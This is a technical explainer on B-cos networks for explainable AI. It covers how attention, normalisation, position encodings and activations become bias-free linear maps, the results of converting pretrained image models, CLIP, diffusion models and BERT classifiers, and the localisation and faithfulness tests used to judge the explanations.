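Attention multiplies each token x by three matrices to produce a query Qx, a key Kx and a value Vx. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is a score. The softmax function turns token i's scores into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

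oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

Once the network has processed the input, the attention weights aᵢⱼ are known numbers, so the output is a sum of tokens, each multiplied by the matrix aᵢⱼV. Attention therefore already has the required form, as Böhle and colleagues point out (2023; journal version 2024). A real attention block runs several of these "heads" side by side, joins their outputs and multiplies them by another matrix, U, which doesn't change the argument.

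In the journal paper, Böhle and colleagues turn only U into a B-cos transform and leave the queries, keys and values linear, because this gave the best results. They suspect that the linear versions work better with the softmax.

### Tokens that steer attention

Queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights, which are part of the dynamic linear map W(x). A token can therefore change the output by changing the attention weights, without being assigned any contribution for that effect. This is an inference from the formula, and the B-cos papers do not report it.

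Suppose token C collects information from A, B and itself, and their values are 4, −2 and 0. The table shows what happens when C's query or key changes but all the values stay the same.

| Case | Attention weights for A, B, C | Contributions of A, B, C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.8, −0.4, 0 | 2.4 |
| C has a different query | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.8, −1.4, 0 | −0.6 |
| C has a different key | 0.35, 0.1, 0.55 | 1.4, −0.2, 0 | 1.2 |

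C can reverse the sign of the output or halve it, but its contribution is zero in each case. In a real network, C would usually receive some contribution because the residual connection also passes C to the next layer. But that contribution reflects C's own content, not its effect on the contributions of A and B.

The map includes the effect of the attention weights, since A's contribution of 2.8 depends on its weight of 0.7, but it doesn't show which token was responsible for that weight. In text, a word like "not" might affect the output largely by changing the attention weights on other tokens. Input×Gradient also tracks influence through the queries and keys, but its contributions no longer sum exactly to the output. Changing the token and running the model again is a more direct check.

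### Normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned bias β:

norm(x) = γ × (x − mean(x)) / σ(x) + β

Subtracting the mean is linear, because the mean is a weighted sum of the entries. Dividing by σ is not linear, but for a given input σ is a known number. For the vector (1, 3, 5, 7), with γ = 1 and no bias, the mean is 4 and σ is 2.236, so the first output is −3 / 2.236 = −1.342. The dot product of the vector with the weights (0.335, −0.112, −0.112, −0.112) gives the same number, up to rounding.

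The bias β doesn't depend on the input, so B-cos models remove it. At inference, batch normalisation subtracts an average stored during training. That average doesn't depend on the input either, so Böhle and colleagues remove the subtraction too.

How much these biases matter depends on the type of normalisation. In the journal paper's small ResNets for CIFAR-10, the bias largely determined which of the top two classes scored higher when the networks used batch normalisation or instance normalisation (which treats each channel of each image separately), but not when they used layer normalisation over the whole image. With normalisation at each position separately, the closest equivalent to a transformer's layer normalisation, the bias even seemed to favour the second-placed class.

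Holding σ constant has a similar effect to holding the attention weights constant. If the last entry of the example vector grows from 7 to 17, σ rises to 6.225 and the first entry's weight on its own output falls from 0.335 to 0.120. The last entry's contribution does not include this weakening effect on the other entries.

Normalisation also interferes with alignment pressure, which works only if the length of a layer's output carries through to the output of the whole model. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023) point out in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* that normalising the next layer's input breaks this link, because the rescaling removes any advantage of a longer output. But unnormalised inputs tend to saturate the softmax and stall training, so they normalise only the copy of the tokens that produces the queries and keys, and compute the values from the unnormalised tokens.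 A bias inside this normalisation does not break completeness, because it can only change the attention weights.

Moving the normalisation also improved accuracy, especially when the transformer was built on a shallow convolutional network. With standard attention, the vectors from the residual connection were far larger than those from the attention block, about 100,000 times larger in one model. Attention therefore had hardly any effect on the output, and the attention maps had little structure. After the move, the two sets of vectors were similar in size. Using B = 1 or B = 2 for the value and output matrices made little difference, which is consistent with the journal paper's decision to keep the values linear.

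The journal paper returns to ordinary normalisation layers, but without biases. In its ViTs, these layers can discard the length of an earlier layer's output, so the case for the ViTs' explanations depends more on test results than on the alignment argument.

### Activation functions and residual connections

Many transformers use GELU as the activation function in the MLP block. GELU multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1:

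GELU(x) = x × [0.5 + 0.5 erf(x/√2)]

Here erf is the error function, and the bracket, which acts as a gate, is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The gate is 0.841 at x = 1 and 0.159 at x = −1, so the outputs are 0.841 and −0.159. Wang and colleagues keep GELU in their language models and treat the gate as the weight. The tangent that Srinivas and Fleuret use for smooth functions would give a different decomposition. At x = 1 the tangent has a slope of 1.083 and an intercept of −0.242, so it would bring back a bias.

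Dividing any activation function's output by its input also gives a weight, but that weight is not always usable. The sigmoid function outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so it acts like a bias, and no weight can produce 0.5 from zero. At x = 0.01 it outputs 0.5025, so its weight would be about 50, and at x = −0.01 the weight would be about −50. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, causes less trouble because it outputs zero at zero. Its weight approaches 1 there, but computing tanh(x)/x at x = 0 still means dividing zero by zero.

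Wang and colleagues work mainly with the language model BERT. Its prediction head computes the class scores from the first token, a marker placed at the start of every text, and includes a tanh. Wang and colleagues remove all activation functions from prediction heads because, they argue, these functions make the explanations less local and numerically unstable. They expect the non-linearity of the B-cos layers to make up for the loss.

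Residual connections need no change. If a block computes W(x)x and the connection adds x, the result is (W(x) + I)x, where I is the identity matrix.

### Gated layers

Llama and many other recent language models replace the ordinary MLP with a gated one, which computes two linear maps of the same input and multiplies them together:

h = SiLU(W_g x) × (W_u x), where SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z)

Either factor could be treated as the signal, with the other as its weight, and the choice can reverse an explanation. Suppose the input is (2, 3), W_g picks out the first number and W_u the second. The output is SiLU(2) × 3 = 1.762 × 3 = 5.285. The second input contributes all of this if W_u x is the signal, and the first contributes all of it if W_g x is. Both decompositions are exact, and so is any weighted average of them.

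In an appendix, Wang and colleagues show how transformer components become bias-free linear maps. They cover B-cos layers, activation functions such as ReLU and GELU, attention and normalisation, but not gated layers, even though their experiments include a Llama model. Extending their treatment of GELU would make SiLU(W_g x) the weight and W_u x the signal. This is a natural convention because W_g is usually described as the gate, but the arithmetic doesn't require it. Under this convention, an input that acts only through the gate would get no contribution, like a token that acts only through its query or key.

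Llama's normalisation is easier to handle because it has no bias to remove. It divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies the result by a learned scale.

### Position

Vision transformers usually encode position by adding a learned vector to each token. If X stands for the image tokens and E for these position embeddings, the network computes

f = W(X + E) = WX + WE

The second term doesn't come from the image. If the tokens supply 7.2 of a logit of 8 and the position embeddings supply 0.8, a map over the pixels adds up to only 7.2. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that this makes explanations based on X alone incomplete. They kept the embeddings in the journal paper's ViTs because they found no harm to interpretability. However, the grid pointing game can't detect this gap, because it measures where the positive contributions fall, not whether they add up to the logit. Pixel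 contributions sum exactly to the logit in the B-cos convolutional networks but not in these transformers.

The journal paper leaves the design of ViTs without such embeddings to future work, although the earlier paper had already tried one. Böhle and colleagues argued there that added embeddings suit B-cos units badly. A unit has to align with its whole input to produce a large output, so it would have to learn combinations of content and position, and might generalise worse. They gave each attention head a learned table P instead, with one number for every pair of positions, and combined it with the matrix of attention scores R in two ways:

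- Additive: softmax(R + P)
- Multiplicative: softmax(R) × softmax(P)

The multiplicative version was consistently more accurate than both the additive version and ordinary position embeddings, though conventional ViTs gained little from it in preliminary experiments. The weights in the additive version always sum to 1, while the products in the multiplicative version usually sum to less. For example, with two tokens and even weights in both factors, each product is 0.25 and the total is 0.5. Signals therefore fade faster from layer to layer, so Böhle and colleagues scaled up the layer outputs by another factor of ten.

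With either table, position affects only the attention weights, so the pixel contributions again add up exactly to the output. Position still influences the output, but it no longer has a separate contribution. Llama's rotary position encoding also affects only the attention weights, because it rotates the queries and keys and leaves the values unchanged.

BERT adds three vectors for each token: one for the word, one for its position and one for which of two texts it belongs to. Wang and colleagues explain the output in terms of the sum of these vectors. This keeps the total exact, but a word's contribution includes the effect of its position. Because the map is linear, one could split each contribution into its three parts.

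### Two sets of vision transformers

In the earlier paper, Böhle and colleagues built their transformers on top of a convolutional network. The first 13, 38 or 87 layers of a trained DenseNet-121 turn the image into features, which the transformer receives as tokens. They used B-cos units in MaxOut pairs for the values, the output matrix and the MLPs, and removed GELU. They trained three standard sizes, Tiny, Small and Base, whose tokens have 192, 384 and 768 numbers. They froze the DenseNet to save computation, but report comparable results for individual architectures that they trained in full.

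With multiplicative position tables, the B-cos transformers were at least as accurate on ImageNet as conventional ones in almost all of the nine combinations of size and depth. The Small and Base models did about as well without MaxOut, and only the Tiny models clearly needed it. Böhle and colleagues advise caution about these results because the accuracy of ViTs depends heavily on data augmentation and training length. The frozen DenseNet also limits how much the models can differ, because both kinds of DenseNet-121 had the same ImageNet accuracy and much of the recognition is probably already done after 87 layers.

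The test in the journal paper is harder because the whole network learns from scratch. Böhle and colleagues trained four model sizes for 90 epochs, both as plain ViTs and with four convolutional layers (a "stem") in front of the transformer. They trained the conventional versions with the same protocol. The table gives percentages, and the last three columns show grid pointing game scores. The conventional accuracies and the Integrated Gradients scores are calculated from the published differences.

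| Model | B-cos accuracy | Conventional accuracy | B-cos map | Integrated Gradients, same B-cos network | Integrated Gradients, conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | 60.0 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 57.6 | 39.8 |
| ViT Small | 69.2 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 41.2 |
| ViT Base | 74.4 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| ViT Large | 75.1 | 75.8 | 74.0 | 56.3 | 41.8 |
| Stem, Tiny | 67.3 | 72.6 | 86.8 | 56.5 | 40.4 |
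| Stem, Small | 74.5 | 75.7 | 87.4 | 57.0 | 41.5 |
| Stem, Base | 77.1 | 76.8 | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |
| Stem, Large | 77.8 | 77.9 | 87.3 | 57.4 | 42.0 |

Smaller B-cos transformers are much less accurate than their conventional versions, by more than 10 points for the plain Tiny model, while the large ones roughly match them. The gap closes partly because conventional models improve little beyond Small size. Going from Small to Large adds 1.4 points to a conventional plain ViT and 5.9 to a B-cos one. Without a stem, a B-cos transformer must be Base size to match a conventional Small one, which has token vectors half as long and therefore about a quarter as many weights in each layer. It's unclear whether the larger B-cos models would still match conventional ones with more data or longer training, which usually help conventional transformers considerably.

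The stem improved both accuracy and localisation. Böhle and colleagues suggest that it gives the first attention layers more meaningful features, so they don't mix patches that look alike but belong to unrelated things. The explanations were also less sparse and changed less when the image moved by a few pixels.

### Localisation and attention rollout

Many people explain transformers by plotting attention. The simplest method shows the attention weights of the last layer. Attention rollout averages the weights over the heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting matrices. Böhle and colleagues note that this is the same chain of matrices as W(x), except that rollout replaces every part other than attention with the identity matrix. B-cos explanations include those other parts as well as attention.

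Attention rollout uses only the attention weights, which are never negative, so it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. It also gives the same map for every class, with only one value per token, whereas W(x) has weights for individual pixels.

Both papers use mosaics of four images for the grid pointing game, so a map with evenly spread contributions scores 25%. The mosaic is twice the width and height of a ViT's normal input. The earlier paper shrinks the mosaic to fit, so the transformer processes four small images at once. The journal paper slides the transformer across the full-size mosaic in overlapping windows, so its input often contains a single image at normal size.

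In the earlier paper, B-cos maps scored on average 2.47 times as high as rollout, the best post-hoc method on the same networks. This ratio is less impressive than it sounds because rollout produces one map for all four classes, so its four scores for a mosaic always sum to 100% and average 25%. The B-cos maps therefore averaged about 62%. They scored 2.32 times as high as Integrated Gradients, the best method on conventional ViTs, which therefore averaged about 27%.

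Integrated Gradients scored much higher in the journal paper, at 55–58% on the B-cos transformers and 40–42% on the conventional ones. The two papers use different networks and different tests. The journal paper also smooths the maps, which helps noisy methods most, while the earlier paper mentions no smoothing. The B-cos maps scored highest in both papers, but the size of their lead depends on how the researchers ran the game.

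The earlier paper also shows how the colour scale can mislead. In one mosaic, the positive contributions summed to 13.6 for "black swan" but only 3.3 for "forklift". Böhle and colleagues normally scale each map to its own largest values, so the two maps looked equally strong. On a common scale, the forklift map was visibly fainter.

### Removing pixels

The earlier paper includes a second test, which the papers on B-cos convolutional networks lacked. For each network, Böhle and colleagues took the 250 images it classified correctly with the most confidence and ranked their pixels by importance. They set up to 25% of the pixels to zero, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. A good ranking makes confidence in the correct class fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the score is the area between the two confidence curves.

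The B-cos ranking scored on average 1.99 times as high as rollout, which was again the next best method on the same networks. B-cos transformers with their own explanations also scored much higher than conventional transformers with any post-hoc method. Böhle and colleagues warn that this second comparison may partly reflect how well each kind of network tolerates missing pixels.

The test may favour the B-cos maps because it replaces a pixel's six numbers with zeros. This reduces the pixel's contribution to exactly zero, and the B-cos method ranks pixels by that contribution. A neutral test would also use other replacements, such as blurring.

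The test also provides little information about pixels that affect the output only through the attention weights. Their contributions are close to zero, so they would tend to fall in the middle of a ranking from most positive to most negative. The test removes at most a quarter of the pixels from either end, so it might never remove them.

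## Converting pretrained image models and CLIP

Training a B-cos network from scratch costs about as much as training a conventional one. Few groups could afford this for the largest image models, which learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or more, and it would discard weights that already work well. In 2024 Arya, Rao and colleagues developed a cheaper procedure called B-cosification. It changes the layers of a trained conventional network and then fine-tunes it, continuing training from the existing weights.

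The procedure first rewrites the network as a B-cos network with B = 1, which leaves every output unchanged. It then removes the biases and raises B to 2, which alters the outputs, so the network needs fine-tuning to recover its accuracy.

### Rewriting the network without changing its output

Conventional image networks take three colour values per pixel, while B-cos networks take six, the three colour values and their complements. Conventional networks also normalise each value by subtracting its average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. To convert a conventional network, Arya and colleagues normalise all six values and split each first-layer weight w into w/2 for the colour value and −w/2 for its complement.

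This works because the normalised complement is always the negative of the normalised colour. Suppose red has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A red value of 0.75 becomes 1, and its complement, 0.25, becomes −1. If the old weight was 0.4, its product with the red value was 0.4. The new weights, 0.2 and −0.2, each give a product of 0.2, so the sum is still 0.4.

Normalisation turns a pixel of exactly average colour into six zeros, so the pixel can't contribute to any class. B-cos networks trained from scratch avoid this by using the six values without normalisation. In a converted network, the contributions add up to the logit only if they are computed from the normalised values, because subtracting the averages acts like a bias on the raw pixels. Arya and colleagues keep the normalisation because the pretrained weights are adapted to it.

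The converted model can keep its ReLUs, because a ReLU outputs the larger of w·x and zero and is therefore a MaxOut pair whose second unit has only zero weights.

The lengths of the weight vectors are more of a problem, because a standard B-cos unit divides its weights by their length, and doing this in a trained network would rescale each unit by a different factor. Arya and colleagues therefore leave the weights alone, so each unit outputs |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) (w·x). They argue that the alignment pressure remains, even though longer weights can again produce larger outputs, because batch normalisation cancels the difference. If a unit's outputs double, so does the standard deviation that the next layer divides them by.

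That answer doesn't cover layers with no normalisation after them, which typically include the final classifier. Arya and colleagues acknowledge this exception and rely on their experiments, in which weights of unrestricted length gave consistently good results.

At this point the network makes the same predictions as before, and its W(x) can be drawn in colour. The pictures are still hard to read, because the original training did not push the weights to align with the input.

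### Removing the biases and raising B

Removing a bias shifts a unit's output. Raising B from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by the absolute cosine, which varies between units. For example, two units that both output 1, with cosines of 0.2 and 0.1, would output 0.2 and 0.1 after the change. The next layer therefore receives a different pattern, which scaling all the outputs up equally can't repair.

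Arya and colleagues tested whether a gradual change would do less damage. They converted a ResNet-18 from Torchvision, a public library of trained models, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet for 90 epochs. The table lists accuracy and grid pointing game scores as percentages.

| Network | Accuracy | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Original conventional network | 69.6 | 21.4 |
| B-cos network trained from scratch | 68.5 | 87.4 |
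| Converted, B = 1 | 70.6 | 33.9 |
| Converted, B = 1.5 from the start | 71.6 | 84.3 |
| Converted, B = 2 from the start | 71.5 | 87.6 |
| Converted, B raised to 2 over 5 epochs | 71.6 | 88.1 |
| Converted, B raised to 2 over 45 epochs | 71.1 | 88.8 |
| Converted, B raised to 2 over 90 epochs | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| Converted, B learned during training | 71.8 | 89.4 |

Raising B gradually brought little benefit. Doing so over all 90 epochs improved localisation by about a point but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, probably because the network reached its final form only as training ended. Learning B gave the best results by a small margin but adds parameters to train. Arya and colleagues chose the simplest option and set B to 2 immediately.

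They also compared removing the biases at once with using weight decay to pull them towards zero during training. All of these networks have B = 2.

| Biases | Accuracy | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 71.2 | 47.2 |
| Removed from the start | 71.5 | 87.6 |
| Decay of 0.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |
| Decay of 0.5 | 71.4 | 90.2 |
| Decay of 0.9 | 71.6 | 91.2 |

Strong decay gave slightly better maps than removal, but Arya and colleagues again chose the simpler option, which also guarantees completeness.

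Readable maps required both increasing B and removing the biases. Localisation reached only 47.2% with B = 2 and the biases kept, and 33.9% with B = 1.

The converted networks are also more accurate than the original, but they were trained for 90 more epochs. Since fine-tuning at B = 1 already raised accuracy by a point, the extra training probably explains much of the gain.

### Accuracy and training time

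Arya and colleagues then converted twelve networks. The last column shows how many epochs of fine-tuning a converted network needed to match a B-cos network trained from scratch for 90 epochs. Accuracies are percentages on ImageNet.

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Epochs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 29 |
| ResNet-50, first weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 46 |
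| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 18 |
| ViT Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 10 |
| ViT Small | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 10 |
| ViT Base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 57 |
| ViT Large | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 66 |
| Stem, Tiny | 72.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 10 |
| Stem, Small | 75.7 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 32 |
| Stem, Base | 76.8 | 77.1 | 76.7 | never |
| Stem, Large | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 | never |

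Converted networks are on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and five of the twelve are more accurate than their pretrained originals. Arya and colleagues report an average training speed-up of 5.2 times, excluding two transformers that never matched the accuracy of their counterparts trained from scratch.

The small transformers benefit most from conversion. The converted ViT Tiny is only 1 point behind the original, while the gap was much larger after training from scratch. This suggests that the larger gap came mostly from the difficulty of training such a network rather than a limit on what it can compute. The comparison isn't exact, because conversion also keeps the original activation functions and weight lengths.

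The ResNet-50 results are less encouraging. The newer weights come from longer training with heavier data augmentation, which made the original network 4.8 points more accurate, but only 0.8 points of that advantage remained after conversion. The B-cos ResNet-50 that Böhle and colleagues trained from scratch for 600 epochs reached 79.5%, better than either converted network, though it needed much more training than conversion did.

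Conversion improved localisation in every architecture. When Arya and colleagues used W(x)x as the map for both kinds of network, the converted networks scored 32.7 to 71.0 points higher than the conventional ones and matched B-cos networks trained from scratch. For a ResNet-50 and the DenseNet-121, the converted networks' maps also scored much higher than the maps that six post-hoc methods, including Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, produced for the original networks.

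These maps explain only the converted network. The original may rely on different evidence, so the maps can't establish why it made a particular decision.

### CLIP and other general-purpose encoders

Many image models now serve as general-purpose encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that can be used for many tasks. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. It is trained on images and their captions so that the embeddings of a matching pair point in similar directions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a goat", and picks the class whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes.

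Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, using a fraction of the compute needed to train it originally. They describe the converted model as highly interpretable, with strong zero-shot performance.

Later work indicates that such conversions can lose a good deal of accuracy. *Align Once to Explain* (2026) reports that ordinary B-cosification lowered the ImageNet accuracy of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, from 84.2% to 75.1%. The paper compares ordinary B-cosification with a new method, ALOE, which converts a copy of a vision transformer and trains it on unlabelled images to reproduce the original's features. The copy can then replace the original in many tasks, so the model needs to be converted only once.

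They report results on ten classification datasets for a ViT-Base trained on labelled images. The table shows the average across all ten and the results on two of them, in per cent.

| Model | Average of ten datasets | ImageNet | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6 | 81.2 | 57.1 |
| Ordinary B-cosification | 74.6 | 77.7 | 46.1 |
| ALOE | 80.4 | 81.1 | 60.3 |

Ordinary B-cosification therefore seems to lose most when the original model is strong. The loss was 3.6 points on the newer ResNet-50 weights, 3.5 on this transformer and 9 on SigLIP 2, but almost nothing on the weaker transformers that Arya and colleagues converted. One likely reason is that a short fine-tuning run on ImageNet can't preserve what a model learned from better training or more data. Training the copy to match the original's features instead removed the loss for the ViT-Base. According to ALOE's developers,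 this method also needs 100 to 1,000 times less data than training from scratch.

### Explaining an image against a text prompt

An encoder has no class logits, but its similarity to a prompt can take their place. Let t be the prompt's embedding and f(x) = W(x)x the image's. The cosine between them is

score = t·f(x) / (‖t‖ ‖f(x)‖) = [tᵀW(x) / (‖t‖ ‖f(x)‖)] x

Once the model has processed the image and the prompt, both lengths are known, so the expression in square brackets is a single row of weights. Multiplying it by the image gives each pixel's contribution to the score. The calculation treats ‖f(x)‖ as a constant, as it does with normalisation layers. The contributions add up exactly to the score if the image encoder adds no constants.

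Suppose an image embedding has two numbers. The dog in a photograph contributes (3, 0) and the lawn contributes (1, 3), so the embedding is (4, 3), which has a length of 5.

| Prompt | Prompt embedding | Contribution of dog | Contribution of lawn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| "grass" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The prompt doesn't have to name a class, so a user can ask about a wheel or a colour without retraining. The map doesn't show which word of the prompt mattered, because the whole prompt enters the calculation as one fixed vector.

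In this example, both regions support both prompts. Zero-shot classification depends only on which score is higher, so it helps to subtract one map from the other. The dog then counts 0.24 against "grass" and the lawn 0.40 in its favour, for a net difference of 0.16. A single map can be misleading if all the prompts have something in common, because every prompt's map will highlight the same regions. CLIP's training does little to prevent this, because adding the same amount to all the similarities doesn't change the softmax output.

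### The loss used for the final layer

The same problem arises when someone trains a classifier, called a probe, on top of a frozen encoder, which is a common way to use such models. The probe is often a single linear layer. To compare BCE with softmax cross-entropy, Gairola and colleagues trained probes on frozen ResNet-50 encoders. These encoders had learned from labels, from CLIP's captions, or by one of three self-supervised methods that need no labels (MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO).

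The table shows grid pointing game scores in per cent. The conventional networks' maps come from Layerwise Relevance Propagation.

| Encoder | Conventional, softmax | Conventional, BCE | B-cos, softmax | B-cos, BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19 | 51 | – | – |
| MoCo v2 | 50 | 80 | 48 | 81 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 | 43 | 71 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 | 43 | 80 |

Changing the loss used to train one layer, which holds less than 10% of the parameters, raised the scores by 18 to 40 points. This change mattered more than how the encoder had been trained. BCE probes also produced more compact maps, and their predictions were more stable when Gairola and colleagues deleted the least important pixels.

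The B-cos maps did not consistently localise better than the post-hoc maps of conventional networks. With a softmax probe, they scored slightly lower. With a BCE probe, they scored about the same for MoCo v2, 5 points higher for BYOL and 12 points lower for DINO. So good localisation does not require B-cos layers, and some of the advantage that B-cos models showed over conventional classifiers in earlier comparisons may have come from their loss rather than the B-cos unit.

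The loss can't fully explain the scores, though. In the ResNet-18 ablation, the networks with B = 1 and B = 2 were fine-tuned the same way but scored 33.9% and 87.6%. For conventional networks, BCE also didn't consistently improve Input×Gradient, the map that corresponds most closely to W(x)x. Layerwise Relevance Propagation scores well by redistributing the output according to its own rules, so its maps don't show the weights the network applied to the input.

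BCE also improved localisation for vision transformers, with little effect on accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points for a DINO encoder and fell by 0.4 and 1.2 points for two others, while localisation improved by 4.4 to 15.7 points for one attention-based method. Attention rollout improved by 0.4 to 4.8 points. This is odd because rollout uses only attention weights, which were frozen. The localisation test uses images that the model classifies confidently, so the two probes may have been tested on different images, in which case differences of a few points mean little.

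Gairola and colleagues also tried probes with two or three layers. On a conventional DINO encoder, replacing a linear probe with three B-cos layers raised ImageNet accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the localisation of Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89%. On MoCo v2, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 71.3% and localisation from 69% to 83%. Conventional multi-layer probes made localisation on ImageNet worse.

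Training such a probe takes little compute, but it converts only the last step of the computation to a B-cos network. The encoder keeps its biases, so contributions traced back to the pixels don't add up exactly unless the encoder is a B-cos network too. Gairola and colleagues were the first to show that B-cos encoders trained with self-supervised methods keep both their accuracy and their readable explanations.

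### Image generators

Text-to-image models are harder to explain because their output is a whole picture. A diffusion model starts with random noise and runs a network repeatedly, each time moving towards a clean image that fits the prompt. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, Bernold and colleagues rebuilt the network of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public text-to-image model, with B-cos layers and some simplifications. They trained it on 100,000 captioned images of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. Only the prompt's representation came from a pretrained model, CLIP.

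The prompt's contributions cannot add up exactly to the output here, because the network also receives the noisy image and the current step number, which act like biases in an explanation of the prompt. Most diffusion models also add fresh noise between steps. Bernold and colleagues avoided this by using a deterministic procedure.

Because of the remaining biases, multiplying W(x) by the prompt gave a picture visibly darker than the one the model generated. This can be partly corrected because, in the six-channel encoding, each colour and its complement should add up to 1. Dividing both by their actual sum restores the brightness. For one picture of a penguin with a green hat, the corrected version had a mean squared error of only 0.0045. This shows that W(x) captured most of what determined that picture, though the division means the result is no longer a plain sum of contributions.

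Bernold and colleagues score each token of the prompt by adding up its contributions to all pixels and channels, taking the absolute value and dividing by the total for all tokens. On average, "flamingo" received 27.8%, "a" 3.0% and "stock", which usually refers to a photograph's licence, 1.3%. When the model failed to draw a shark, "shark" received 0.18%. Bernold and colleagues suggest using such low scores to detect images that don't match their prompt. The shark mismatch was an easy case to detect, since sharks weren't one of the five subjects in the training data.

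The score can also miss colour changes because of the encoding. A token that makes a pixel redder raises the red channel and lowers its complement, and these two contributions cancel in the sum. A colour word could therefore change much of the picture and still score near zero.

The B-cos models produced worse pictures than a conventional model trained the same way. The best B-cos pictures came from a version that used CLIP's full text encoder and predicted the noise instead of the clean image, but its explanations were poor. Padding tokens, which only fill the prompt to a fixed length, received about 45% of the total score, and the penguin's orange beak was bright blue in the picture reconstructed from the map.

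## Converting BERT-type models into explainable text classifiers

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned general patterns of English by predicting masked words in books and Wikipedia articles. It can't classify texts until someone fine-tunes it on labelled examples, a much shorter stage that also trains its prediction head. The image classifiers in the previous section could already do their task when Arya and colleagues converted them, but a pretrained BERT has to both learn its task and adapt to B-cos layers. Wang and colleagues found it most efficient to do both in a single fine-tuning run.

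### The recipe

The conversion has three steps:

1. Remove every bias, including those in the attention and normalisation layers, and the activation function in the prediction head.
2. Replace the linear layers with B-cos layers that start from the pretrained weights.
3. Fine-tune the whole model on the task with binary cross-entropy (BCE).

The first step makes the token contributions sum exactly to each class score. The second carries over what BERT learned in pretraining, though perhaps not all of it. Wang and colleagues give the standard B-cos formula, so the new layer keeps only the directions of the pretrained weights, whereas Arya and colleagues also kept the lengths of those weights. Wang and colleagues set B to 1.5 for two of their datasets and 1.25 for the third, lower than the usual 2 for images.

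The third step uses the same settings as conventional fine-tuning: five epochs, batches of 16 texts, and at most 512 tokens per text. Each epoch took 5 to 40 minutes on one Nvidia H100 GPU, depending on the dataset, so the longest conversion took a little over three hours.

Wang and colleagues calculate a token's contribution the same way as a pixel's, but use the 768 numbers of its embedding instead of the colour channels. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), and the weights were (2, 1, −3). The products would be 1.0, −0.2 and −0.3, so the token would contribute their sum, 0.5, to the logit.

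Another common way to score a token is by the length of the vector of products, which is 1.06 here. A length is never negative, so it can't show evidence against a class, and the lengths don't add up to the logit. Summing the products also scored better in Wang and colleagues' faithfulness tests.

The total includes contributions from the start marker and end separator that BERT adds to the text, so part of a class score can come from tokens that aren't words.

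### Accuracy on three tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the recipe on three datasets:

- AG News contains short news items on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology.
- IMDB contains film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative.
- HateXplain contains social media posts, which the model classifies as toxic or not toxic.

They report that accuracy fell by only about 1 point on AG News and HateXplain, but their BERT results on HateXplain show a loss of 2.13 points, from 80.77% for the conventional model to 78.64% for the B-cos model. On IMDB, accuracy fell by 3.06 points, from 94.06% to 91.00%, so the converted model misclassifies about 50% more reviews (9.0% instead of 5.9%).

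The IMDB loss was larger, at 4.21 points, in the first version of the paper, a February 2025 preprint that used B = 1.5 for all three datasets. The revised version, which the machine-learning journal TMLR accepted in December 2025, used B = 1.25 for IMDB.

Wang and colleagues used a random half of the AG News and IMDB test sets for validation but say that they measured accuracy on the complete test sets, so it is unclear whether the two overlapped. If they did, the accuracies may be slightly too high. This would affect both kinds of model, so the comparison between them should change little.

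### Three tests of faithfulness

A token's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, so even when contributions sum exactly to the model's output, the top-ranked words may not be the ones the prediction depends on. Two of the three tests check this by masking words.

Comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted probability falls after masking the tokens ranked most important. Suppose a model gives a 40-token news item a 95% probability of being about sports. Masking the top four tokens (10%) lowers this by 40 points, to 55%. The test repeats this for the top 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, and averages the nine falls. A higher score is better because it means the top-ranked tokens mattered more to the prediction.

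The sufficiency test keeps the top-ranked tokens and masks the rest. If the same four tokens give a probability of 93%, the fall is 2 points. The test averages this fall over the same nine percentages, and a lower score is better. The score can be negative, because a model may be more confident without the words that counted against its prediction.

As with blacked-out pixels, some of the change in probability may come from the masking itself. Wang and colleagues therefore added a third test, the sequence pointing game (SeqPG), which adapts the grid pointing game to text. It works as follows:

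1. Take texts that the conventional model classifies correctly, and cut them to the median length for the dataset: 50 tokens for AG News, 256 for IMDB and 25 for HateXplain.
2. Keep those that the model still classifies correctly with at least 75% confidence.
3. Join two texts from different classes in random order.
4. For each of the two classes, compute the share of the positive contribution that falls on the matching text, and average the two shares.

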